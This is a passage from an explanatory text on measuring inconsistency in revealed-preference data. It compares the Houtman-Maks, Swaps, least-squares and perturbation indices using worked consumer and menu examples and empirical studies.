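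Under the Afriat and Varian losses, comparing the possible savings settled this case. The Houtman-Maks loss instead counts a purchase as one failure whether the consumer could have saved a quarter of the budget or a thousandth of it.

In the five-purchase example, bundles 1 and 2 conflict, and so do bundles 3 and 4. Removing the conflicts requires discarding one purchase from each pair, so the index is 2, and there are four ways to choose the two purchases.

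| Purchases removed | Comparisons that remain |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 over 1, 4 over 3, 5 over 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 over 1, 3 over 4, 5 over 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 over 2, 4 over 3, 5 over 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 over 2, 3 over 4, 5 over 1 |

Only the ranking of bundle 5 over bundle 1 appears in every row. Purchase 5 belongs to no cycle, so no smallest removal includes it. An analyst can therefore conclude that the consumer prefers bundle 5 to bundle 1, as with the Varian loss and the sum aggregator, but can't conclude the two other rankings that the Varian loss gave.

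Repetition can break such ties. Alice and Bob, the two consumers in Echenique's example, have the same Afriat index. Removing Alice's single lapse makes her other nine purchases consistent, so her Houtman-Maks index is 1 and every minimiser agrees with the taste that guided those nine. Each of the five purchases Bob made with one taste conflicts with each of the five he made with the other, so his index is 5 and the analyst has no reason to discard one group instead of the other.

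### Finding every largest consistent subset

There may be more than one smallest set of periods whose removal makes the data consistent, and Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, set out to find them all. They used the strong axiom of revealed preference, which is slightly stricter than GARP because it also forbids cycles of different bundles in which no preference is strict. They credit A. Y. C. Koo with the earlier idea of counting the largest number of consistent periods. Koo, whose studies of food purchases by 250 households began in 1963, concluded that nearly every family made relatively few inconsistent choices.

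Houtman and Maks represent each purchase as a point, with an arrow to every other purchase whose bundle it is revealed preferred to. The task is to delete as few points as possible so that no cycle of arrows remains. In the five-purchase example, their algorithm first sets purchase 5 aside because it lies on no cycle. It then picks a point, say purchase 1, and splits the problem in two:

- In one branch, it deletes purchase 1, which ends the first conflict.
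- In the other branch, it keeps purchase 1 and joins each arrow into it to each arrow out of it. The arrows from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2 become an arrow from purchase 2 to itself, which means that purchase 2 has to go.

Splitting on purchase 3 in the same way produces the four removals in the table. In larger datasets, the algorithm stops exploring a branch once it can't match the best solution found so far. This saves a lot of computation, but finding even one smallest removal is still hard in general.

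### Why a best fit always exists

For a dataset with T observations, the loss is a whole number from 0 to T, so some utility function always attains its minimum, the index. This holds even if the analyst allows only a narrow family of functions. If the analyst allows all well-behaved functions, applying Afriat's construction to any largest consistent subset produces a minimiser.

The function built earlier for the running example, with efficiency levels of 1 and 0.87, already minimises the Houtman-Maks loss. It rationalises the first purchase but not the second, so its loss is 1, and moving the second efficiency level closer to 0.875 doesn't change that. By contrast, similar functions could always bring the Afriat loss a little closer to 0.125.

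Chen and colleagues show that the Houtman-Maks loss is the only one of the five losses with a well-behaved minimiser for every dataset, so its index is zero only if the data satisfy GARP. In the variant where the first bundle is (4, 4), the Afriat index is zero despite the violation, while the Houtman-Maks index is 1. The Houtman-Maks index can also differ between a person with one weak cycle and a person with many, even when the Afriat index is the same for both. However, the Houtman-Maks index can jump when a purchase changes by a tiny amount.

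### Mistakes that carry no information

Discarding a purchase makes sense if it reveals nothing about the person's tastes, perhaps because a research assistant mistyped a quantity or the shopper was buying for a guest. He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, describe the calculation as removing the fewest outliers needed to make the remaining choices exactly optimal. In terms of consideration sets, the consumer considered every affordable bundle on the trips that are kept, but only the bundle they bought on each discarded trip.

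The Houtman-Maks loss reflects a different view of error from the Afriat and Varian losses, and it can rank people differently. Chen and colleagues computed all three indices for 267 American households, using two years of scanner data on soda and other non-alcoholic drinks. The Afriat and Varian indices ranked the households very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The Houtman-Maks index had a correlation of only 0.44 with the Afriat index and 0.64 with the Varian index.

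Discarding a purchase loses any information it carried. In the second purchase of the running example, the consumer bought (2, 5) for 12 when (6, 2) would have cost 10. Reducing that budget to just under 10.5 removes the conflict with the first purchase but still leaves (2, 5) revealed preferred to (6, 2). Discarding the purchase removes this comparison too, and the minimiser 2a + b ranks (6, 2) higher, at 14 against 9. Halevy and colleagues give this loss of ranking information as a reason to prefer the money metric when people choose from budgets.

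Treating the discarded choices as outliers is least convincing when every choice is slightly imprecise. He and Hu simulated consumers who aimed to spend three quarters of their budget on one of two goods but missed that target by a random amount each time. They also simulated consumers who chose at random. The table gives the average share of choices in the largest consistent subset. For the imprecise consumers, it uses the higher of two noise levels.

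| Number of choices | Imprecise consumers | Random consumers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 52% |
| 500 | 89% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 38% |

The imprecise consumers were just as careful in the longer datasets, but their scores fell because each small deviation had more purchases to conflict with. An analyst who treated the discarded choices as uninformative would throw out about one in six of the 1,000 choices, even though the same process generated them all. The share of choices kept also cannot be compared between datasets of different lengths. With 200 observations, for example, keeping half of the choices indicates little consistency, because random choice achieves the same share.

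### Choices without prices

The loss can be computed without prices, from a record of what was available and what the person chose. For menus drawn from a finite list, the loss of a ranking is the number of choices in which the person passed over something ranked higher. Suppose a diner chose soup over salad on five visits, salad over pasta on four, and pasta over soup once. The ranking soup, salad, pasta conflicts only with the choice of pasta over soup, so its loss is 1. Every other ranking has a loss of at least 4, so this ranking fits best, and the index, which is the smallest loss of any ranking, is 1.

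Even when prices exist, the index uses little of the information in them, because GARP depends only on whether another bundle would have cost less than the chosen one, the same or more. He and Hu prove that Afriat's inequalities remain a valid test of consistency if the analyst replaces each cost difference with any number of the same sign. They use this result to compute the index for ordinary budgets, budgets with curved boundaries and finite menus.

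### A slip and a gross error count alike

The Houtman-Maks loss ignores the sizes of the cost differences, so it can select preferences that imply far more waste than the data require. In the earlier three-purchase example, bundle 1 conflicts with bundles 2 and 3, and the smallest removal that makes the data consistent is purchase 1 alone. This would still be so if bundles 2 and 3 had each cost only 5% of what the consumer spent on bundle 1. Every preference that minimises the loss would then rank bundle 1 last and imply that the consumer wasted at least 95% of that budget, although reducing two budgets by 10% each would have explained the data.

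Apesteguia and Ballester raise the same objection for menus. In their example of one rare lapse on the full menu, the index is the same whether the person picked the second-best alternative or the worst. They trace this to a formal property of the index. Suppose two menus share only one alternative, and a person mistakenly chooses it from the two menus combined. The index gives this lapse the larger of the two values it would give for choosing that alternative from each menu separately. If the index accounted for severity, one would expect it to add the two values.

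Measuring severity in money does not always help. Suppose a diner has 10 to spend on one of three dishes, and the best costs 5, the second best 8 and the worst 10. Whether the diner orders the second best or the worst, the budget has to fall by half before the best dish becomes unaffordable, so the Varian loss for this ranking is the same for both mistakes. If the best dish cost 9.90 and the second best at least as much, ordering the worst would count as a mistake of about 1%. Apesteguia and Ballester conclude that monetary values need not match the welfare ranking, and that measures based on them can mislead.

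This reply is strongest when people choose whole items. With divisible goods, a utility function that puts a missed bundle far above the chosen one usually implies that a much smaller and cheaper quantity of the missed bundle would have been as good as the chosen one, so the money metric reflects the size of the mistake. In the three-purchase example, there is little reason to ignore a waste of 95%. For a menu of dishes, prices may be a poor guide to the size of a mistake, but that doesn't mean all mistakes are equally bad.

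Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry in which 128 children and young adults each chose from 11 menus of bundles. Removing two choices makes subject 119 consistent, while subject 60 needs three removals and so looks less consistent. But subject 60 passed over only three better bundles and subject 119 passed over five, using the ranking that minimises this number for each subject. Such reversals were uncommon. Among the 58 participants with any inconsistency, counting removals and counting better bundles passed over gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

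## Counting better options passed over: the Swaps loss

The *Swaps loss* of a ranking is the number of available options it places above the chosen one, added up across all the person's choices. If a diner orders the worst of ten dishes, that choice adds nine to the loss, while ordering the second best adds one. The Houtman-Maks loss counts these as equal mistakes, and the Afriat and Varian losses need prices to distinguish them.

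### Counting on menus

Apesteguia and Ballester define the loss for options drawn from a finite list. Each observation consists of a menu A and the option a that the person chose from it, and f(A, a) is the share of all observations in which this menu and this choice occurred together. The Swaps loss of a strict ranking P is

The Swaps loss S(P; f) is the sum, over all pairs (A, a), of f(A, a) times the number of options in A that P ranks above a.

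The Swaps index is the lowest value of this loss over all strict rankings. At least one ranking attains this minimum, because a finite list has finitely many rankings. The name comes from the number of swaps needed to bring the chosen option to the top, as *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) explains.

Suppose a diner visits a restaurant 15 times. On ten visits it offers soup, salad and pasta, and on the other five the soup has run out.

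| Dishes on offer | Orders of soup | Orders of salad | Orders of pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, salad, pasta | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Salad, pasta | – | 2 | 3 |

Under the ranking soup, salad, pasta, the three orders of salad from the full menu each passed over one better dish, and the one order of pasta passed over two. On the shorter menu, the three orders of pasta each passed over salad. The total is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, so the loss is 8/15, or about 0.53. This ranking is the best, since soup, pasta, salad has a total of 9 and the other four rankings have totals of at least 11.

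The Houtman-Maks loss gives a different answer. The ranking soup, salad, pasta leaves seven orders unexplained, while soup, pasta, salad leaves six. Both rankings fail to explain the four orders of salad or pasta on the full menu, and the Houtman-Maks loss counts those failures equally. It therefore ranks salad and pasta by the shorter menu alone, where the diner ordered pasta three times and salad twice. The Swaps loss also reflects that the diner ordered salad more often than pasta when soup was available.

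A quicker way to calculate the loss is to count, for each pair of dishes, how often the diner ordered the lower-ranked one when the higher-ranked one was on the menu, and then add up these counts. Over both menus, the diner ordered salad five times when pasta was available and pasta four times when salad was available. Ranking salad above pasta therefore adds 4 to the total, and the opposite order adds 5. Because the loss depends only on these pairwise counts, finding the best ranking is equivalent to a well-studied ranking problem in computer science.

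The best ranking may go against the majority of choices for some pairs, because it has to be transitive. It can even place option x above option y when the person never chose x with y available, which conflicts with a welfare criterion that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009.

Rankings can also tie for the lowest loss. If a person chooses soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup once each, three rankings tie with a loss of 1/3. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that such ties are exceptional when frequencies can take any values, since the datasets that produce them have measure zero. Ties are more common in small datasets with one choice per menu.

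### From menus to budgets

A budget set contains infinitely many bundles, so there is no use in counting the better ones. Apesteguia and Ballester propose measuring the space they occupy instead. This is an area when there are two goods and a volume when there are three, and the same measure extends to any number of goods. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, the Swaps loss of a utility function is

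The Swaps loss S(U; D) is the sum, over all observations t, of the size of the set of bundles x with pₜ·x ≤ pₜ·qₜ and U(x) > U(qₜ).

In the running example, the consumer bought (4.5, 3) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. If a well-behaved utility function ranks (4.5, 3) above (2, 5), it must also rank every bundle with at least 4.5 units of good 1 and at least 3 units of good 2 above (2, 5). On the second trip, buying (4.5, 3) would have left 1.5 unspent, enough for 1.5 more units of good 1 or 0.75 more units of good 2. The affordable bundles with at least as much of each good as (4.5, 3) therefore form a right triangle with corners at (4.5, 3), (6, 3) and (4.5, 3.75). Its area is ½ × 1.5 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

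If the function instead ranks (2, 5) above (4.5, 3), the first purchase is the mistake. Buying (2, 5) at prices (2, 1) would have left 3 unspent, enough for 1.5 more units of good 1 or 3 more units of good 2. The triangle now has corners at (2, 5), (3.5, 5) and (2, 8), and its area is ½ × 1.5 × 3 = 2.25. If the function gives the two bundles equal utility, the loss includes both areas.

A result of Chen and colleagues implies that well-behaved functions can bring the loss arbitrarily close to the smaller area, so the Swaps index is 0.5625. The second purchase is the mistake, as it is with the Afriat and Varian losses.

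A function can fit well by one loss and poorly by another. The function built earlier to come close to the Afriat index assigns each bundle (a, b) the smaller of 2a + b − 9 and 50(a + 2b) − 522. Its Afriat loss is 0.13, barely above the index of 0.125, but its Swaps loss is about 7.0, more than twelve times the Swaps index. This function ranks most bundles that cost between 10.44 and 12 on the second trip above (2, 5). The Swaps loss counts all of these better bundles, while the Afriat loss depends only on the cheapest one.

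A utility function comes close to 0.5625 only if its indifference curve through (2, 5), the line of bundles exactly as good as (2, 5), stays close to the second budget line except for a notch reaching down to (4.5, 3). Apesteguia and Ballester's version for budgets excludes this unusual shape by admitting only convex preferences, for which a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. The mixtures of (2, 5) and (4.5, 3) then also count as passed over. The smaller triangle grows to an area of 1.5, with corners at (2, 5), (4.5, 3) and (6, 3), and the larger one grows to 3.75. The second purchase is still the mistake, but the larger loss is now 2.5 times the smaller instead of four times.

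Without the convexity requirement, the Swaps loss has a simple link to cost ratios. Each triangle is a scaled-down copy of the budget set that contains it. Both budget sets have an area of 36, and the triangles cover 1/64 and 1/16 of that area, the squares of the possible savings of 12.5% and 25%. With L goods, an observed bundle that ranks above the chosen one accounts for a share of the budget set equal to (1 − cost ratio) to the power L. The Swaps loss therefore penalises large savings more than proportionally, as the Varian loss does with the sum of squares.

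In the earlier example with three goods and three purchases, bundle 1 conflicts with bundles 2 and 3. Ranking bundle 1 last implies savings of 15% and 14% on the first purchase, and the better bundles occupy a volume of about 0.0014. Ranking it first implies savings of 10% on each of the other two purchases, with a total volume of about 0.00025. Because the second volume is smaller, bundle 1 ranks highest under the Swaps loss, as it does under the Varian loss with the sum of squares but not with the plain sum.

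### Seven axioms and one formula

Apesteguia and Ballester also justify the loss by listing properties that an inconsistency index for menus should have. They prove that an index has all seven properties below if and only if it is the Swaps index multiplied by a positive constant.

| Axiom | What it requires | Fails for |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in the frequencies of observations cause only small changes in the index. | Afriat |
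| Rationality | The index is zero exactly when one ranking explains every choice. | None of the three |
| Concavity | Pooling two datasets gives an index at least as high as the weighted average of their separate indices. | None of the three |
| Piecewise linearity | The possible datasets divide into as many groups as there are rankings. Within a group, the index of a mixture is the weighted average of the separate indices. | Afriat |
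| Ordinal consistency | When a rare mistake occurs in otherwise consistent data, only the ranking of the options on that menu affects its severity. | Afriat |
| Disjoint composition | A rare mistake on a large menu counts the same as choosing that option from two smaller menus that together make up the large one and share only the chosen option. | Afriat, Varian, Houtman-Maks |
| Neutrality | Renaming the options does not change the index. | Afriat, Varian |

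The proof starts with the groups of datasets that piecewise linearity provides. Two consistent datasets with different rankings cannot belong to the same group, because linearity would give their mixture an index of zero, while Rationality requires a positive one. Each group therefore corresponds to one ranking. Within a group, the index is a weighted sum of the frequencies, with a separate weight for each menu and choice. By Rationality, the weight is zero if the choice is the best option on the menu and positive otherwise. Continuity extends this to datasets on the boundary between groups, and concavity implies that the index is the lowest of these sums over all rankings.

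The remaining axioms determine the weights. Ordinal consistency makes each weight depend only on how the ranking orders the options on that menu. Disjoint composition splits the weight into a sum with one term for each better option, as if the person had faced a menu of just that option and the chosen one. Neutrality requires equal weights for pairs that occupy the same positions in two rankings. Since the options outside a pair don't matter, every pair must have the same weight. The weight of a mistake is therefore a constant times the number of better options passed over, which is the Swaps formula.

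The Houtman-Maks index fails only disjoint composition, because it takes the larger of the penalties for the two smaller menus instead of adding them. The Varian index also fails disjoint composition, because only the cheapest better option affects its penalty. It fails neutrality as well, because the options have different prices.

The Afriat index fails five of the seven axioms, mostly because it ignores how often a mistake occurs. A mistake made once in a thousand choices counts as much as one made once in ten, but it stops counting when its frequency reaches zero. The continuity axiom concerns frequencies, not prices and quantities, so the Houtman-Maks index can satisfy it and still jump when a purchase changes slightly.

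The disjoint composition axiom distinguishes counting better options from counting unexplained choices, so much of the case for the Swaps loss depends on it. Apesteguia and Ballester defend it by arguing that welfare economics builds on comparisons between pairs of options, so a measure of welfare loss should too. But the axiom also implies that overlooking nine almost identical dishes is nine times as bad as overlooking one. Someone who thinks the diner lost only the difference between the best dish and the one they ordered has reason to reject the axiom.

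### Weights for pairs and positions

Two variants of the loss relax the assumption that every better option counts equally. The *non-neutral Swaps index* drops neutrality and gives each pair of options its own weight. If a person chose a over a better option x, the penalty is w(x, a), which the analyst can base on prices or other known attributes. For example, passing over a better house could count for more than passing over a better sandwich.

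The *positional Swaps index* drops ordinal consistency instead, and its weights depend on where the two options stand in the candidate ranking. An analyst who thinks the top option is far better than the rest could set a high penalty for passing it over and a low one for choosing the tenth over the ninth. In an earlier draft, Apesteguia and Ballester describe this variant as a way to use information about the utility of each position in the ranking.

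If an index satisfies only the first four axioms, its penalty for a mistake can be any positive function of the menu, the choice and the ranking. The Swaps, Houtman-Maks and Varian indices for menus all belong to this family. The penalty is the number of better options passed over in the Swaps index, always 1 in the Houtman-Maks index, and a share of the budget in the Varian index. The Afriat index is outside the family because it fails two of the four axioms.

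The analyst can also restrict which rankings to consider. Suppose the options are four lotteries, x, y, z and w, and that expected utility theory requires a person to rank x above y exactly when they rank z above w. A person chooses x over y in 40% of observations, y from a menu of x, y and w in 30%, and w over z in the other 30%. Without the restriction, the best ranking is x, y, w, z, with a loss of 0.3. With the restriction, it is y, x, w, z, with a loss of 0.4. The restriction therefore raises the loss by 0.1. It also reverses the order of x and y, because the choice of w over z now counts as evidence for ranking y above x.

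Requiring strict rankings penalises people who are indifferent between options. Someone who chooses each of two options half the time has a Swaps index of 0.5, the highest possible for a single pair. An index proposed in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) instead gives a perfect score to a person who chooses every option on every menu equally often. Unlimited ties would explain any data, so for bundles of goods Apesteguia and Ballester allow ties only if a bundle with more of some good and no less of any other still ranks strictly higher.

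### Eleven menus and 128 subjects

The experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry is well suited to the Swaps loss because each menu was a short list of three to seven bundles of two goods. Of the subjects, 74% of the 31 seven-year-olds, 38% of the 42 eleven-year-olds and 35% of the 55 people aged 21 violated GARP.

Apesteguia and Ballester fitted a ranking to each subject's 11 choices, considering only rankings in which more is better. They found 70 subjects fully consistent. On average, the seven-year-olds passed over about 1.4 better bundles, the eleven-year-olds about 0.8 and the 21-year-olds about 0.9. One 21-year-old passed over 15, the most of any subject.

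Among the 58 inconsistent subjects, the Swaps index had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a count of contradictory pairs of choices, but only 0.51 with the Afriat index. Its correlation with the Houtman-Maks index was 0.97, partly because most of these subjects made few and small mistakes, which left little room for the two indices to differ. For 45 of them, the number of better bundles passed over equaled the number of choices that must be discarded to make the rest consistent, and 34 of those 45 passed over just one bundle.

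One exception is subject 119, who looked less inconsistent than subject 60 by the Houtman-Maks index but more inconsistent by the Swaps index. The two losses also fit different preferences to subject 119, as three of the subject's choices show.

| Bundles on offer | Choice of subject 119 |
|---|---|
| (6, 0), (4, 1), (2, 2), (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (5, 0), (4, 1), (3, 2), (2, 3), (1, 4), (0, 5) | (4, 1) |
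| (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 6) | (2, 0) |

The smallest removal discards the second and third of these choices and keeps the first, which ranks (0, 3) above (4, 1). The bundles (2, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 5) all contain at least as much of both goods as (0, 3), so they must also rank above (4, 1). Another of the subject's choices ranks (3, 2) above (4, 1) as well. The subject therefore passed over four better bundles on the second menu and two on the third, six in all.

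Reversing the ranking of (0, 3) and (4, 1), so that (4, 1) is higher, lowers the Swaps loss. The first choice becomes a third mistake, which passes over one bundle, but the mistake on the second menu gets smaller because only (3, 2) and (2, 3) still have to rank above (4, 1). The total falls to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

Subject 12 illustrates the weaker agreement with the Afriat index. This subject's Afriat index is only 0.125, because the conflict that determines it involves savings of 12.5%. The subject chose (2, 3) for 8 on one menu when (3, 2) cost 7, and chose (3, 2) for 8 on another when (2, 3) cost 7. But three choices must be removed to make the rest consistent, and the subject passed over six better bundles. Subject 119 has a higher Afriat index than subject 12 but a lower Swaps index. Apesteguia and Ballester conclude that the Afriat index puts such people in the wrong order, though this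 assumes that the number of bundles passed over measures harm better than the money wasted does.

### What counts as one option

Counting options requires deciding what counts as a single option. Suppose a restaurant offers chicken and fish, and a diner orders chicken on six of ten visits and fish on the other four. The diner passed over a better dish four times if chicken is ranked first and six times if fish is, so the ranking that minimizes the Swaps loss puts chicken first.

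Now suppose the menu lists chicken with rice and chicken with noodles as separate dishes. The diner doesn't care which one they get and orders each three times. If both chicken dishes rank above fish, the diner passed over two better dishes in each of the four fish orders and one better dish in three of the chicken orders, for a total of 11. Ranking fish first gives a total of 9, the lowest of any ranking, so minimizing the Swaps loss now puts fish first. Minimizing the Houtman-Maks loss now does too, because ranking fish first leaves six orders unexplained instead of seven.

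This conclusion is reasonable if the diner has a strict ranking of three distinct dishes and sometimes makes mistakes, since they ordered fish most often, but it is wrong if the two chicken dishes are the same to them. The non-neutral variant can correct this with a penalty of one half for each chicken dish passed over in favour of fish and a tiny penalty for picking the wrong chicken dish. Placing chicken first then gives a loss of just over 4, compared with just over 6 for placing fish first. But the analyst must already know that the chicken dishes are near duplicates, so part of the preference is an input to the calculation.

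With budgets there is no list of options to divide up, and switching from litres to pints doesn't affect comparisons because it rescales every area by the same factor. But the relative weight of large and small savings depends on the number of goods. In budget sets of equal size, a saving of 20% counts four times as much as a saving of 10% with two goods, and 32 times as much with five. Recording apples and pears separately instead of as fruit can therefore change which purchases count as mistakes, even if every cost ratio stays the same.

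The size of the budget set also matters, as Alice's example shows. Her single lapse conflicts with five of her other nine purchases. Treating the lapse as the mistake gives a Swaps loss of 0.32, while treating the five purchases as mistakes gives 0.06 each, or 0.30 in total. Minimizing the Swaps loss therefore means treating the five purchases as mistakes and ranking (1.8, 0.2) above (0.3, 0.9). This happens because the budget set had an area of 2 at the time of the lapse and only 1.5 on the other five occasions. If the analyst divides each area by the area of its budget set, the totals become 0.16 and 0.20, and the lapse counts as the mistake.

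Another question is whether to include bundles that leave money unspent. Such bundles make up nearly all of the area of a budget set, but a shopper who always spends the full amount never chooses among them. If we count only bundles on the budget line, the better bundles in the running example take up 12.5% of the second line or 25% of the first. These percentages are the savings that the Varian loss adds up. For Alice, this measure treats the lapse as the mistake, as the Varian loss does with the sum aggregator.

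The right loss depends on the kind of mistakes consumers make. Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, consider a consumer who sometimes picks a bundle uniformly at random from the whole budget set. If two bundles are drawn this way, the second is better than the first with probability one half under any preference with negligible ties. The random choices therefore add the same amount, on average, to the Swaps loss of every such preference, so they do not favour any of them.

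This fails if the consumer always spends the full budget and makes random mistakes only along the budget line. Lu and Netzer show that the preference with the lowest Swaps loss is then systematically distorted, because it is chosen to fit those mistakes as well. They suggest that the analyst may avoid the problem by describing choices with one fewer dimension, so that the measure covers only the bundles the consumer was actually choosing among.

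## Distance from predicted choices: the least-squares loss

A consumer who means to buy (4, 4) but buys (4.5, 3) has missed by half a unit of one good and one unit of the other. The *least-squares loss* measures mistakes by such distances. For each budget, the analyst finds the bundle that maximises a candidate utility function and squares its distance from the bundle the consumer bought. The loss is the sum of these squares. Halevy and colleagues describe minimising a distance between predicted and actual bundles as the common method of fitting a utility function to one person's choices.

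### Moving bundles instead of shrinking budgets

In the form that Chen and colleagues use, the loss is

The least-squares loss is LS(U; D) = inf Σ (qₜ − q̃ₜ)′ Wₜ (qₜ − q̃ₜ), where the infimum is over all bundles q̃₁, …, q̃_T such that each q̃ₜ maximizes U on the t-th observed budget.

If several bundles on a budget maximize U, the loss uses the one nearest to the observed choice. The matrix Wₜ holds the weights, with one row and one column per good. It must be positive definite, so any gap between qₜ and q̃ₜ adds a positive amount to the loss. If Wₜ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each term is the ordinary squared distance.

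In the running example, the two budget lines cross at (4, 4), and one of the bundles has to move past that point to make the choices consistent. With equal weights, moving (4.5, 3) to (4, 4) gives a loss of 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, while moving (2, 5) there gives a loss of 2² + 1² = 5. The least-squares index is therefore 1.25.

Moving the first bundle to (4, 4) is not enough, because that leaves the weak cycle from the earlier variant of the example, which still violates GARP. The bundle has to move slightly further, for example to (3.99, 4.02), which would have cost 12.03 on the second trip. The loss is then about 1.30. It can get arbitrarily close to 1.25 but cannot equal it.

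The Afriat, Varian and Swaps losses all treat the second purchase as the mistake, but the least-squares loss treats the first as the mistake. With these two budgets, there is a reason for the disagreement. The first bundle, (4.5, 3), lies only slightly inside the second budget, so a small cut to that budget or a small move of the bundle makes it unaffordable on the second trip and ends the conflict. Cutting the budget corrects the second purchase, while moving the bundle corrects the first.

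The difference shows up clearly in two utility functions, each of which fits well by one loss.

| Utility of (a, b) | Predicted purchases | Afriat loss | Least-squares loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of 2a + b − 9 and 50(a + 2b) − 522 | (4.5, 3) and (12, 0) | 0.13 | 125 |
| Smaller of 2a + b − 9 and 100(a + 2b) − 1,200 | (3.99, 4.02) and (2, 5) | 0.56 | 1.30 |

The first function, which came close to the Afriat index of 0.125, predicts that the consumer would buy only good 1 on the second trip. The second function predicts both purchases fairly well, but implies that the consumer could have done as well on the first trip with less than half the money. Any function with a least-squares loss close to 1.25 must rank (4.5, 3) below a bundle very near (2, 5), so it implies that the consumer wasted at least about a quarter of the first budget.

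But the utility function need not rank (4.5, 3) below (2, 5) itself. A concave function can have its maximum on the second trip's budget at (2.01, 4.995), fall steeply just below 2.01 units of good 1, and rank (2, 5) lowest of the three bundles. The distance between (2, 5) and (2.01, 4.995) adds only 0.000125 to the loss. The least-squares loss constrains where the best bundle on each budget lies, but it barely constrains how the purchased bundle compares with others unless the analyst also limits how abruptly utility can change.

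Repeated choices count in the total, as they do with the Varian loss. Alice followed one taste in nine periods out of ten. Moving her lapse to the point where the budget lines cross adds 0.18 to the loss, while moving the five purchases that conflict with it would add 1.6 each, so the lapse counts as the mistake. Bob switched taste every period and needs five moves of 0.18 each, so his index is 0.90, compared with 0.18 for Alice.

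### Choosing the weights

Plain distance depends on the units in which the goods are measured. Suppose the second purchase had been (3.2, 4.4), which also costs 12. Moving the first bundle to (4, 4) still gives a loss of 1.25, but moving the second gives a loss of only 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, so the second purchase counts as the mistake. If the analyst records good 1 in half-units, each gap in good 1 doubles and its square quadruples. The losses become 2.00 and 2.72, and the first purchase counts as the mistake instead.

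Comparing budget shares avoids this. If each diagonal entry of Wₜ is the good's squared price divided by the square of total spending, the loss compares the fractions of the budget spent on each good. In the running example, the consumer spent 75% of the first budget on good 1, but would have spent 67% on it by choosing (4, 4). Moving the first bundle gives a loss of about 0.014, and moving the second gives a loss of about 0.056.

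Using shares removes the dependence on units, but the analyst must still judge how to weight the gaps. A gap of five percentage points counts the same for salt as for rent, and the same on a large budget as on a small one. An analyst who knows that the records of one good are unreliable may want to give that good less weight, which the general matrix allows.

### Varian's objection

Varian objected that distance "has little economic content", because a consumer can be far from the predicted bundle and still almost as well off. Suppose two goods cost 1 and 1.01, and a consumer with 12 to spend buys 11.88 units of the second good and none of the first. Let a and b be the quantities of the two goods. Under the utility function a² + b², which ranks extreme bundles above mixtures, the predicted choice is 12 units of the first good. The squared distance is about 285, yet the consumer wasted only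 1% of the budget. If utility is the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b, which ranks mixtures higher, the predicted choice is about 5.97 units of each good. The squared distance is then only 71, but the consumer wasted 34% of the budget.

The least-squares loss therefore favours the second function, although the consumer's all-or-nothing purchase is almost exactly what one would expect from the first. Halevy and colleagues argue that scoring a function by distance implicitly assumes that bundles closer to the chosen one are better. Only convex preferences justify that ranking, and revealed preference theory does not require convexity. They add that the method uses too little of the information in a choice. A consumer who buys a bundle has passed over every other affordable bundle, and the money metric takes all of them into account, whereas the least-squares loss considers only the one that the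 function predicts. They see support for this criticism in their experiment, which compared how well the two methods predict further choices.

### Errors in recording and in carrying out a choice

The best reply is that some mistakes are errors in quantities. A household may forget to record a purchase, or a subject in an experiment may click slightly to one side of the intended point on a budget line. The size of such an error is unrelated to how much welfare would have been lost if the choice had been deliberate, so distance is a more natural measure of it than wasted money.

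Varian had taken this approach in 1985, before raising his objection, to study whether firms minimise costs. He later described it as finding the consistent data nearest to the observed data. The analyst then considers whether errors of the required size are plausible. If the true choices are consistent, the sum of the squared true errors cannot be less than the smallest sum that restores consistency, which is 1.25 in the running example. If the errors along each budget line are independent and normal, a test at the 5% level rejects utility maximisation only when their standard deviation is below about 0.46 units. An analyst who thinks the records could easily be half a unit off has no grounds to reject it. The test is conservative because the true errors may be much larger than the smallest errors that restore consistency.

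Jones and Edgerton (2009), in *Testing Utility Maximization with Measurement Errors in the Data*, analysed two ways to build such tests for consumers, with errors in either prices or quantities. Aguiar and Kashaev (2021) showed that ignoring measurement error can lead researchers to reject utility maximisation too often. When they allowed for errors in recorded consumption, survey data on single-person households supported a version of the theory in which people plan spending over time. An earlier test that did not allow for errors had suggested otherwise.

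However, the least-squares loss suits only some of these errors. Well-behaved utility functions always predict that the consumer spends the full budget, so every correction moves a bundle along its budget line. A mistake in dividing a fixed budget also moves the bundle along that line. But if a household forgets to record a carton of milk, the recorded quantity and total spending are both too low, and moving the bundle along the wrong budget line cannot recover what the household bought.

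Varian's objection and this reply concern different uses of the data. Distance helps an analyst judge whether faulty records could explain an inconsistency. If the records are accurate and the analyst wants to know how badly a person chose, distance can mislead in the way Varian described.

### How far each choice must move

Researchers often know only roughly what someone chose. Credit card records, for example, give only a lower bound on spending if the person also pays in cash. *Coarse Revealed Preference* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) represents each observation by a budget Bₜ and a set Aₜ of bundles that the person may have chosen from it. The data have a *coarse rationalisation* if, for some utility function, every Aₜ contains a best bundle from Bₜ.

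They also use this idea to measure inconsistency when the choices are known exactly. The analyst draws a neighbourhood around each purchase, keeps the budget fixed, and enlarges the neighbourhoods until a coarse rationalisation exists. The *perturbation index* measures how far the neighbourhoods have to extend.

Hu and colleagues check a given set of neighbourhoods with a generalisation of GARP that they call the never-covered property. The test looks for observations whose possible choices are all worse than something else the person could have had. In the running example, let each neighbourhood contain the points on the budget line within a distance r of the purchase.

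- If r is less than √1.25, or about 1.12, every point near (4.5, 3) would have cost less than 12 on the second trip, and every point near (2, 5) would have cost less than 12 on the first. Each neighbourhood lies strictly inside the other budget, so no consistent pair of choices exists.
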